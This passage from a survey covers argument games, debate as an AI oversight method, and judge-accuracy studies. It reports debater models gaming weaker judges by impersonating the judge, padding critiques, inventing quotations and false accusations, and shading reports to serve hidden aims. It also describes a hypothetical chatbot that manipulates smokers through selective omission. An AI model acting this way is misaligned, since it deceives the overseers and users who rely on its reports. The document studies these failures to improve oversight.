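The condition is that anyone who loses after disclosing all their arguments would also have lost after hiding some of them. This nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply.

They therefore add a simpler test. One argument *indirectly defeats* another if a path of attacks with an odd number of steps leads from the first to the second. If no participant holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats their own focal argument, the rules are strategy-proof.

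The test works because a new argument harms the arguments it attacks, helps the arguments those attack, and so on, alternating along each path. If every path from the new argument to the focal argument has an even number of steps, the new argument can help the focal argument but cannot harm it. If a participant first discloses only the focal argument and then adds the others one at a time, no addition can turn a win into a loss, so full disclosure is at least as good as any smaller selection. Paul fails the test because the path from D to A has three steps.

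Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose Paul also knows that a government official supervised the inspection. This answers Olga's objection, and nobody can dispute it. A is then accepted whether or not Paul discloses D, so he has no reason to hide D.

The result also depends on what the participants want. In the 2008 paper, they want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, as politicians might if they lose face whenever a judge rejects one. Rahwan and Larson proved that honesty is then a dominant strategy if no participant's arguments directly or indirectly defeat one another. They also claimed that this condition is necessary, but Paul's four-argument dispute is a counterexample. If Paul has the same aim, he gets one argument accepted whether he discloses everything (D) or hides D (A), and full disclosure is never worse for him, whatever the others do. In Rahwan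 and Larson's example of profitable hiding, the participant in Paul's position has a second argument that B attacks, so hiding D gains two accepted arguments and loses only one. A designer who misjudges the participants' aims may therefore think the rules are strategy-proof when they are not.

If participants can also invent arguments, the simple test must also require that no argument a participant lacks directly or indirectly defends their focal argument. Few real disputes would pass. If the garage's owner stayed away, for instance, Paul could make up the story about the court overturning the fine.

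Such restrictions are common in mechanism design. As Rahwan and colleagues point out, general strategy-proofness tends to require giving up other desirable properties, so positive results usually limit what participants can know or want. The limit here is severe, because only people whose own arguments cannot hurt their case pass the test, and they had little reason to hide anything. A half-truth works by leaving out an argument that would have changed the verdict. Bob, who wanted Alex to believe that the state would save Hortis, held an argument that directly attacked that claim, so he would have failed the test.

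Opponents provide some protection against concealment, and the theorem leaves this out. If Olga knows that a higher court restored the fine, she will disclose it herself, because it defends her argument about the garage. Hiding D therefore helps Paul only if Olga doesn't know about it, which is one reason many courts make the parties exchange documents before a trial.

Another approach is to assume that participants have goals that give them a reason to be open. *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2016) describes a couple planning a dinner party. He will buy meat or fish, she will buy red or white wine, and each knows only their own preferences. Both benefit from meat with red wine or fish with white, and neither benefits from the other pairings, so they talk to find a good one. With suitable definitions of what each participant gains from the dialogue,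 Fan and Toni prove that both will tell the truth and disclose what is relevant. These assumptions are plausible for a couple planning a meal, but less so for a seller and a buyer.

### Disclosing less and disclosing everything

In *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) accept hiding arguments as a normal part of adversarial argument. They think calling this dishonest is harsh, because a player doesn't know which arguments would survive if everyone disclosed everything. In their games, a proponent and an opponent take turns adding arguments from their private stocks to a shared one, and neither can withdraw an argument. Each move must give the disputed claim the status that the player wants, and a player who cannot do this loses.

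A murder case illustrates why a player might hold back information. The prosecutor says that the police found the suspect's ID card near the scene, and the suspect replies that someone had stolen it. When the prosecutor says that only the suspect was near the scene, the suspect answers that he was at "facility A" at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so his alibi refutes his claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this point if the suspect had not said where he was.

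Two small sets of rules show that disclosing more can hurt or help. Here, a ⇒ b means that a is a reason to conclude b unless there is evidence to the contrary, and ¬b means "not b". Both players know the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b. The story about a tenant's deposit is invented.

In the first set, a means the flat is clean, d means there is a tin of paint in the cupboard, and f means the lease forbids alterations. The tenant wants to establish b, that he should get his deposit back.

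| Tenant's private rules | Landlord's private rules |
|---|---|
| a ⇒ b: a clean flat earns the deposit back | c ⇒ e: redecorating is an alteration |
| d ⇒ c: the paint shows that he redecorated | e, f ⇒ ¬b: a forbidden alteration forfeits the deposit |
| c ⇒ b: redecorating earns the deposit back | |

If the tenant says only that the flat is clean, he wins. The landlord has no rule that leads to c, so he cannot show that there was an alteration. If the tenant also mentions redecorating, he supplies c, and the landlord can then derive e and argue for ¬b. Neither side's rules are stronger, so b is no longer established.

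The landlord has blocked b but has not proved ¬b. The extra disclosure therefore makes the tenant lose only if blocking b is enough for the landlord to win, as blocking the prosecution's claim is for the defence in a criminal trial. Governatori and colleagues also define a version in which the opponent must prove the opposite claim. In that version, the tenant could safely have disclosed everything.

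In the second set, a and b mean the same as before, but d now means that the lease bans smoking, f means that a neighbour smelled smoke, and c means that the tenant smoked indoors.

| Tenant's private rules | Landlord's private rules |
|---|---|
| a ⇒ b: a clean flat earns the deposit back | f ⇒ c: the smell shows that he smoked |
| d ⇒ ¬c: tenants usually obey a ban, so he did not smoke | d, c ⇒ ¬b: smoking despite a ban forfeits the deposit |

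If the tenant says only that the flat is clean, the landlord can derive c, argue for ¬b and block the claim. If the tenant discloses both rules, the evidence about smoking conflicts, so c is not established. The landlord's argument for ¬b needs c, so it fails and the tenant wins.

This case for openness is weaker than it appears, because a tenant who has another turn can wait for the accusation of smoking and answer it then. The result also depends on a logic in which an unresolved conflict about c removes any argument that relies on c. Governatori and colleagues associate this logic with the civil standard of proof, under which the side with the better evidence wins. The more cautious grounded labelling leaves b undecided even after full disclosure.

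### How hard it is to choose a move

A player with 20 private arguments who cannot tell in advance which will help and which will hurt has more than a million selections to consider. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) proved that choosing a move is NP-complete for arguments built from rules like the tenant's.

A later proof, which Governatori and colleagues outline, turns a logical puzzle known to be hard into an argument game. The puzzle is to make a formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For each variable x, the player holds one rule that asserts x and one that asserts ¬x. Playing both rules establishes neither x nor ¬x. Shared rules establish the disputed claim if every part of the formula is true, so finding a winning move amounts to solving the puzzle.

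Governatori and colleagues report similar results for Dung's graphs. When a method allows several labellings, the difficulty also depends on whether the player wants the argument accepted in one labelling, in all of them or in a majority.

| Labellings used | Accepted in at least one | Accepted in all | Accepted in a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded (always exactly one) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
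| Complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Stable (nothing undecided) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | NP^PP-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and Σ₃ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. NP^PP-complete problems, which involve counting labellings, are at least as hard as any of these. Under the grounded labelling, a player can check any one move quickly, but finding a good one is hard. Under the preferred labellings, even checking whether a move gets an argument accepted in all of them is hard.

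### Spies and colluding lawyers

So far, players have argued for themselves, but people often use lawyers or software agents, whose interests may differ from their own. In the murder case, a bribed prosecutor could leave out the claim that only the suspect was near the scene. The suspect would then have no need to give his alibi, and his lie about the stolen card would stand.

Governatori and colleagues study two kinds of corruption. In *espionage*, a player learns the other side's private arguments. In *collusion*, one player deliberately lets the other win, and both try to make the game look normal. Suppose the opponent could win by playing B₁ against the proponent's claim and later answering the proponent's reply, C, with D. A colluding opponent can play B₁ together with B₂, an unnecessary argument that attacks her own D. After the proponent plays C, the opponent has no effective move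 left and loses.

An auditor can enforce standards against this. One standard requires players to move if they can. Another forbids any argument that a player could drop from a move without spoiling its effect, so it would rule out B₂. Governatori and colleagues accept a standard only if following it never prevents an honest player from winning. A rule to play as few arguments as possible fails, because one argument that answers two objections may be easier to rebut than two separate answers.

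The auditor can use the public record to check for unnecessary arguments. To check whether a player who gave up still had a move, the auditor needs that player's private arguments, though the player's own client might be able to do this check instead.

No set of acceptable standards can expose all collusion. Suppose the opponent has two possible replies, and the proponent can answer only one of them. An honest opponent doesn't know which one, so an acceptable standard cannot forbid either reply. A colluding opponent can therefore choose the losing reply on purpose and claim to have chosen it by chance.

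Evaluating arguments under the *naive* semantics leaves no room for corruption, but it has a serious drawback. The judge finds the largest possible sets of arguments that do not attack one another. An argument belongs to all these sets only if it conflicts with no other argument, so answering an objection never fully restores the argument it attacked. The arguments the players hold then determine the result, provided the players move whenever they can. Governatori and colleagues consider this semantics unsuitable for strategic argument.

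The last defence is computational difficulty, an idea from a 1989 paper on elections in which Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed that people may not try to manipulate a vote if working out how is too hard. In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2016) calls a game resistant to corruption if exploiting the corruption is harder than playing honestly. Under the grounded labelling, finding an ordinary move is NP-complete, planning a collusive game is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and finding a sure way to win with stolen information is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still. Under the stable labellings, resistance to collusion depends on the players' aims. Governatori and colleagues report that banning unnecessary arguments makes those games resistant for all the aims they examined.

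These results describe how difficulty grows in the worst cases. A dispute with five arguments is easy to rig, and a spy may profit from a good strategy without finding a perfect one. Governatori and colleagues recognise that worst-case results may not reflect practice and call for experiments to measure how hard the problems usually are. Honest players also have to solve hard problems, and the ban on unnecessary arguments can add to their work. Even where resistance is strong, it mainly protects clients from disloyal representatives. It does little to protect a judge or listener from half-truths, because the games allow players to hide arguments.

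### What free text would require

All these results assume that the participants agree on what the arguments are and which attack which. Heckett and Conitzer point out that earlier work on mechanism design for argument takes these relations as given and covers only withholding. When people argue in ordinary language, someone has to work the relations out. Paul might say that the garage's legal position "has changed more than once". This alludes to the restored fine but does not clearly contradict the garage's owner. Whether Paul has disclosed D then depends on who, or what program, turns his words into a graph. The guarantees would carry over only if speakers could not gain by changing their wording.

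The designer would also need to know what each speaker wants and which arguments each could make. Governatori and colleagues note that aims can change during a case, for example when a defence lawyer gives up on an acquittal and tries for a mistrial. The arguments available to a language model are even harder to identify, because it can produce new ones on request. Nobody could check every path from those arguments to the argument it is defending. A verifier would also have to catch invented claims reliably, which may require as much knowledge as settling the dispute.

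Even when the rules are strategy-proof, participants have to play well enough to benefit. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested older language models, chosen because they still made mistakes, in second-price auctions for items worth up to $49. Gemma 3 bid $5.30 too little on average. The error fell to $0.30 when the price rose in steps and the model only had to decide whether to stay in. In a separate task, which matched students to schools, a short explanation of why honesty was safe reduced errors in the models' rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts to think about the other participants made play worse overall. More capable models already played almost truthfully, so playing well enough is probably the easiest requirement to meet. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also found that truthfulness varied between models, and it warns that strategy-proofness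 in a simple auction is a narrower guarantee than it may seem.

Another option is to restrict what participants can report. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has several models judge whether an answer is factually correct and report only "correct" or "incorrect". Each model's reward depends on its own report and the others'. The paper proves that honesty is a model's best strategy if all the others are honest. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the others do. With only two reports to choose from, nobody has to decide which argument attacks which, but the reports leave out the reasons for the verdicts.

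## Whether a debate before a judge favours the truth

In Rahwan and Larson's mechanism, the judge considers every disclosed argument and applies the grounded labelling without error. Most real judges have less time and hold opinions of their own. They are an audience in the rhetorical sense, with beliefs and weaknesses that a speaker can study, but they also decide who has won under dialectical rules.

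### What a listener can learn from two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked which rules of debate would let an uninformed listener learn the most. In their model, the listener chooses between two outcomes. Each of five aspects supports one outcome or the other, and the right choice is the outcome that at least three support. Two debaters know all five aspects. Each wants a particular outcome whatever the facts, and can reveal only aspects that support it. Neither can lie about an aspect. A debater could prove the case by revealing three aspects, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total.

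The aspects can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein counted the combinations in which the listener chooses wrongly under the best possible rules, and treated a coin toss as half a mistake.

| Form of debate | Fewest mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater gives an argument, then the other replies | 3 |

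To make only three mistakes, the listener has to treat some replies as better than others. In one such rule, the second debater wins only with a reply from this list:

| Opening argument | Replies that win |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | aspect 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first debater opens with aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3. All aspects have equal weight, so these two arguments alone would leave the debaters level. But the second debater would have won with aspect 2, so the listener can infer that aspect 2 supports the first debater. The first debater then has two aspects and needs at least one of the remaining two, which has a probability of 3/4, so the listener decides for the first debater.

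If the first debater opens with aspect 3 and the second replies with aspect 1, the first debater wins again, because only aspect 4 answers aspect 3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair of arguments where neither is a good reply to the other. Unlike a strategy-proof rule, which would get the debaters to disclose everything, this rule lets the listener learn from what they leave out.

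People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels.

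A listener may reasonably take a failure to mention Manila as an admission that Manila supports the other side, so this preference need not be a fallacy, even though distance has nothing to do with the question. Glazer and Rubinstein make the general point in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that debaters often mean more than they literally say. The students' habit is still not optimal, because requiring debaters to answer an Asian city with an Asian city, and a non-Asian city with a non-Asian one, leads to seven mistakes in the model, more than letting one debater speak alone.

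The mistakes disappear if the first debater can make claims without proving them. He names three aspects that he says support him. He can now lie, but the second debater wins by showing that one of the three does not support him.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, hoped that the same asymmetry would let people judge answers from AI systems that know far more than they do. In their proposal, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and each system tries to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

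A short debate can settle a large question because it follows only the point in dispute. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many are in each half, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. Bob knows that the second count should be 10, so he challenges that half, and Alice must divide it in the same way. After at most seven divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a billion numbers, thirty divisions would be enough.

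Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the judge runs a suitable polynomial-time procedure, perfect play over a polynomial number of moves can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer without hearing an opponent can settle only problems in NP.

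The proof assumes a judge who applies the procedure correctly and responds to nothing else. A human judge would have to recognise the truth about the last disputed point and let that point decide the debate, even if the loser's other points still sounded convincing. The judge would also have to give up a false belief when the argument required it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, one of the errors in NAG's user model, and left open whether people are good enough judges. They suggested a majority vote among several judges if one was not enough.

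The proof also assumes very capable debaters. In the original protocol, the honest side might need to simulate an exponential number of steps of a computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs to simulate only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side can simulate exponentially many. The judge must still decide the last point correctly in these protocols.

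### When true facts mislead

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which debates can go wrong even though nobody lies. They call a debate *truth-promoting* if the correct answer always wins when both sides play as well as they can. Their simplest case is the *feature debate*. The world is a list of features w = (w₁, w₂, …), and the question asks for the value of some function f(w) between 0 and 1. The debaters know w and give answers a₁ and a₂. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The judge then forms a belief f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features, and the payoffs are

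u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and u₂ = −u₁.

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. Debaters can therefore mislead the judge only through their choice of facts.

The truth wins in this invented case. A car is safe (f = 1) if its brakes and steering are both sound, and unsafe (f = 0) otherwise. The judge initially gives each part an even chance of being sound. Both parts are in fact sound, Paul answers 1, Olga answers 0, and there are two rounds. Paul reveals the brakes and then the steering, so f̂ = 1 and he wins with a payoff of 1. Olga can reveal the paint and the seats, but they don't affect the result. More generally, if the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them without help, so the debate is truth-promoting.

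Now suppose safety also requires sound tyres and a working airbag, and the car has both. Paul has time to reveal only two of the four parts. Olga could reveal the other two, but she talks about the paint and the seats again. The judge's final belief is ½ × ½ = ¼, and Olga's payoff is

|¼ − 1| − |¼ − 0| = ½.

The debater wins with the wrong answer, although everything she said was true. Kovařík and Carey call such questions *unfair*, because one side needs many facts to make its case while the other only has to withhold them. A debater who foresaw the result would do best to answer ¼, which is what the judge would end up believing but is also wrong.

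Debaters can also mislead the judge with relevant facts. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each fact independently multiplies the odds by some factor. Suppose the odds that a car is reliable start out even. Paul has five facts that each double the odds, and Olga has one that divides them by four. Both use their best facts first, and when Olga runs out of relevant facts, she talks about the car's paint, which has no bearing on its reliability.

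| Rounds | Odds that the car is reliable | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 ÷ 4 = 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 32 ÷ 4 = 8 | 0.89 |

The full evidence favours the car by eight to one, but after one round the judge thinks the car is probably unreliable. More rounds correct the error.

The judge is partly to blame. Kovařík and Carey's judge updates on each fact as if nobody had selected it, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's listener asks why a debater did not say something else. A judge who reasoned like that listener would notice that Olga, who wanted to show that the car was unsafe, never mentioned a fault in any of the four parts. One fault would have won her the debate, so the judge could conclude that there was none. This inference works only if the judge knows that Olga would have known about a fault.

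Debate works poorly on two other kinds of question. In the first, a debater can raise an objection in one move that takes several moves to answer, and so use up the judge's patience. In the second, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker wins. Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from the second problem. If repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed changes the payoffs much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

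### Experiments on judge accuracy

To find out whether debate helps, researchers need questions with known answers and a baseline. The baseline can be the judges' answers before the debate, or *consultancy*, in which a single system argues unopposed for one answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a study in which people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time. Language models that imitated people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

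In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. The study involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. The researchers also tried several language models as judges.

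| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people was statistically significant, but they started below 50%, so some would have improved just by dropping a wrong belief and guessing. They finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy condition, but with roughly a hundred people per condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The result for weighted votes is more encouraging and supports the suggestion by Irving and colleagues about using several judges.

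Some model judges showed belief bias. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they gave it a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. In both cases, the model moved further towards what it already believed. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when that model began with a false belief.

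*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic, which was free to agree, assessed the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and its score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

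Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory that a debate narrows a question down to something the judge can check, and so helps only if the judge checks it.

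Most of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the figures for particular judges will date quickly.

### Training debaters to persuade

If one side in every debate argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest side's share of wins. So if accuracy rises when both sides are trained to persuade, the training has helped the honest side more, and if accuracy falls, it has helped the dishonest side more.

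In early experiments, debate favoured the honest side. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters were optimised for persuasiveness, and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found the same after training models to debate against themselves. Khan's debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which gave the honest side evidence to quote. What the honest side gains is less clear when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

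Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went to her, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob.

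When Alice trained alone, she learned to fool the judge. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell, and late in training nearly all her answers contained remarks in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

But Bob had also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques over a limit of at most 150 words. When they weakened the judge by letting it reason much less, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of mistakes she had not made. They suspect that debate training teaches debaters to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

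In a further test, they used the answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions himself, he learned to do it accurately, so he could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but struggled to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent. On this evidence, an opponent makes lying less rewarding, but a true argument does not always persuade the judge.

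### Debaters who learn the judge's biases

A rhetorician would have expected Bob's behaviour. Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, so a debater who learns from wins and losses builds a model of the judge, including the judge's biases. If exploiting some of those biases is easier than arguing from the facts, the debater will exploit them.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much cognitive biases affect human judges. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by using fallacies, jargon, extra length, or a structure that kept returning to early information. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

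The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Each style had an estimated effect of between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one of six model judges and put off none of them. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on some judge, not of rhetoric in general. This estimate is still relevant because training also keeps the tricks that work.

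The effect did not depend on which side was right, so it does not show that rhetoric favours liars. If both sides used the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the tricks might also distract the judge from the evidence, which would hurt the honest side more. Liu and colleagues never had both sides use a style in the same debate, so their results do not show whether either would happen.

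Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the style. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

### Changing the payoffs or adding rounds

The word limit in the mathematics experiment was a simple way to change the payoffs, and it worked against one known bias, but it also stopped Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. A designer who relies on such penalties has to find each bias before the debaters do.

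*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a more general change, in what the debaters try to minimise. Suppose each tries to minimise its worst-case losses. For the debater that responds to proposed answers, the worst case is an opponent who is always right, against whom it loses all T rounds whatever it says. Every strategy, even a useless one, is then equally good by this measure, and the paper proves that such debaters can leave the judge making many mistakes. In the same example, the judge makes few mistakes if the debaters minimise *regret*, which is usually defined as how much worse they did than they could have done against the same opponent. The responder then has regret if it misses a real error, but none if the answer was correct. This gives debaters a reason to look for errors, but the result does not deal with a judge who believes invented ones.

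More rounds give the honest side time to answer. They corrected the judge in the example with five weak facts and one strong one, and they helped in the mathematics experiment when the judge was weak. Once Alice could reply to Bob's bluffs, her accuracy with the weak judge nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no reply, although she resorted to capital letters and accusations. The extra round made no difference with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, and a single critique gave most of the gain.

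Longer debates can create a different problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways, and can choose one that also serves a hidden aim. Paul might prove that his car is safe with true facts that also make a rival manufacturer look bad. The verdict would be correct, but the judge would be left with an impression of the rival that nobody had examined.

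Holland and colleagues analyse this in one of Brown-Cohen's protocols, in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses only if an opponent catches a report that is too inaccurate. The debater can shade every report slightly without being caught. Each shaded report reveals only a little about the hidden matter, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work. They measure the information in the transcript, so their analysis does not show how far a human judge would be misled.

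### Measurements that would decide

If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a fixed judge should stay accurate or improve as training makes both debaters more skilled, but if it is easier to exploit the judge's biases, as the rhetorical objection holds, accuracy should eventually fall. Kenton and colleagues measured this for mathematics, where a judge can work through the disputed step. Researchers also need to measure it for questions that call for judgement but have answers they know, such as forecasts that have since come true or failed. They should use human judges as well as models, and compare debate with a consultant who has had the same amount of training.

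Liu's experiment needs one more condition, in which both sides use the biasing style. If judges are then as accurate as when neither side uses it, the effects cancel out and debate can tolerate the style. If judges are less accurate, the style does harm even when both sides use it.

The reversal test that Kovařík and Carey proposed would take little effort to run. In Liu's study, judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas in the feature debate any advantage goes to the last speaker. But each story in Liu's study had a fixed speaking order, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the stories.

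Researchers could test the value of extra rounds by keeping the total number of words fixed and varying how many replies each side gets. They could then compare debates that end on a point the judge can check with debates that do not. If the theory is right, replies will help mainly in the debates that end on a checkable point.

None of these tests would detect a debater who wins honestly while misleading the judge about something else. To detect this, researchers have to ask about neighbouring questions after the debate. Carro and colleagues did so with one group and found that 58.4% of answers were correct, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate. The difference was not statistically significant. Their debaters had no hidden aim, so a fuller test would give one debater a hidden aim and check whether the judge's answers to the neighbouring questions got worse.

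## Where fitting an argument to its audience becomes manipulation

A debater can prove something true while leaving a false impression about something else, without lying and perhaps without breaking any rule. Advisers are in a similar position whenever they choose what to mention. Some tailoring is plainly manipulation, but clearly not all of it is, since any good doctor talks differently to an anxious patient than to a careless one. The dialectical and rhetorical views differ on where manipulation begins.

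Suppose the chatbot that talked to Ruth and Ian about smoking also tries to get smokers to book a yearly lung scan. Suppose too that of 1,000 smokers like them, 20 would die of lung cancer within ten years without scans and 16 with them. With scans, about 250 would get a false alarm, and 20 of those would have a biopsy for a spot that turns out to be harmless.

Ruth's mother died of lung cancer, and the listener model rates the disease as her greatest fear. The chatbot tells her that lung cancer often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, and that yearly scans cut deaths from it by a fifth. Ian dreads hospitals, so the chatbot tells him that a scan takes ten minutes and involves no needles. Every statement is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention false alarms to either of them, because that would lower the predicted chance of a booking. Both book a scan, believing that it has no drawbacks.

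### Strategic manoeuvring

A dialectician would ask whether the chatbot broke a rule of discussion. Pragma-dialectics defines a fallacy as a breach of the rules for a critical discussion, so speakers can adapt to their audience as much as they like as long as they keep the rules. Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser developed this idea into a theory of *strategic manoeuvring*, meant to end the long separation of dialectic from rhetoric. *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998), an early statement of the project, acknowledges that pragma-dialectical analysis had until then concentrated on the dialectical side of what people say.

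In this theory, people who argue want to win but also have to be reasonable, and strategic manoeuvring is the attempt to do both. A speaker can manoeuvre by choosing which points to make, by adapting to what the audience wants or fears, and by choosing the wording. The chatbot did all three with Ruth. It chose early detection from the points it could have made about scans, adapted to her fear, and described the benefit as "a fifth" rather than as 4 people in 1,000.

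Manoeuvring *derails* when it breaks a rule, and the result is a fallacy. In *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, van Eemeren points out that derailments easily escape notice because they can look very much like sound moves. He adds that the criteria for keeping a rule vary somewhat with the setting.

*Rhetoric in a Dialectical Framework* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2015) reproduces a list of rules that ends with a "usage rule" against wording that is "insufficiently clear or confusingly ambiguous". If Ruth takes "a fifth" to mean that scans save one smoker in five, the chatbot arguably broke this rule, and it could have avoided the problem by giving both death rates. But the rule doesn't cover the chatbot's silence about false alarms, because that isn't a fault of wording. If Ruth had asked about drawbacks, the chatbot would have had to answer or visibly dodge the question. She didn't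 ask because nothing it told her suggested there were any.

A further rule could close this gap. Bermejo-Luque (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Rhetoric and their Role in Argumentation Theory*, proposes judging arguments by the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. A good argument must then be relevant, clear, and adequately informative in both quality and quantity. The chatbot's argument fails on quantity because it omits the one-in-four chance of a false alarm, which anyone deciding about a scan would want to know. How much information is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. A poster on a bus can reasonably leave out more than a doctor can, and a designer would have to decide whether the chatbot is more like the poster or the doctor.

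### Objections from both sides

Bermejo-Luque also objects to strategic manoeuvring on rhetorical grounds. The theory explains the rhetorical part of an argument by what the speaker wants to achieve, but words affect people in ways that speakers neither intend nor foresee. In her example, someone offers a hungry friend milk and cookies that they baked that morning. If the friend loves home-made cookies, the offer will seem like more than a way to deal with hunger, whether or not the speaker knew this. She therefore separates an utterance's *rhetorical meaning*, the effect the speaker wants, from its *rhetorical import*, the effect it is likely to have on that listener.

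The distinction matters for programs. Suppose an older chatbot with no listener model gives every smoker the two facts that Ruth heard. Nobody has chosen those facts for her, but they mean the same to her as if someone had. An analysis that starts from the speaker's strategy would have nothing to examine in this case.

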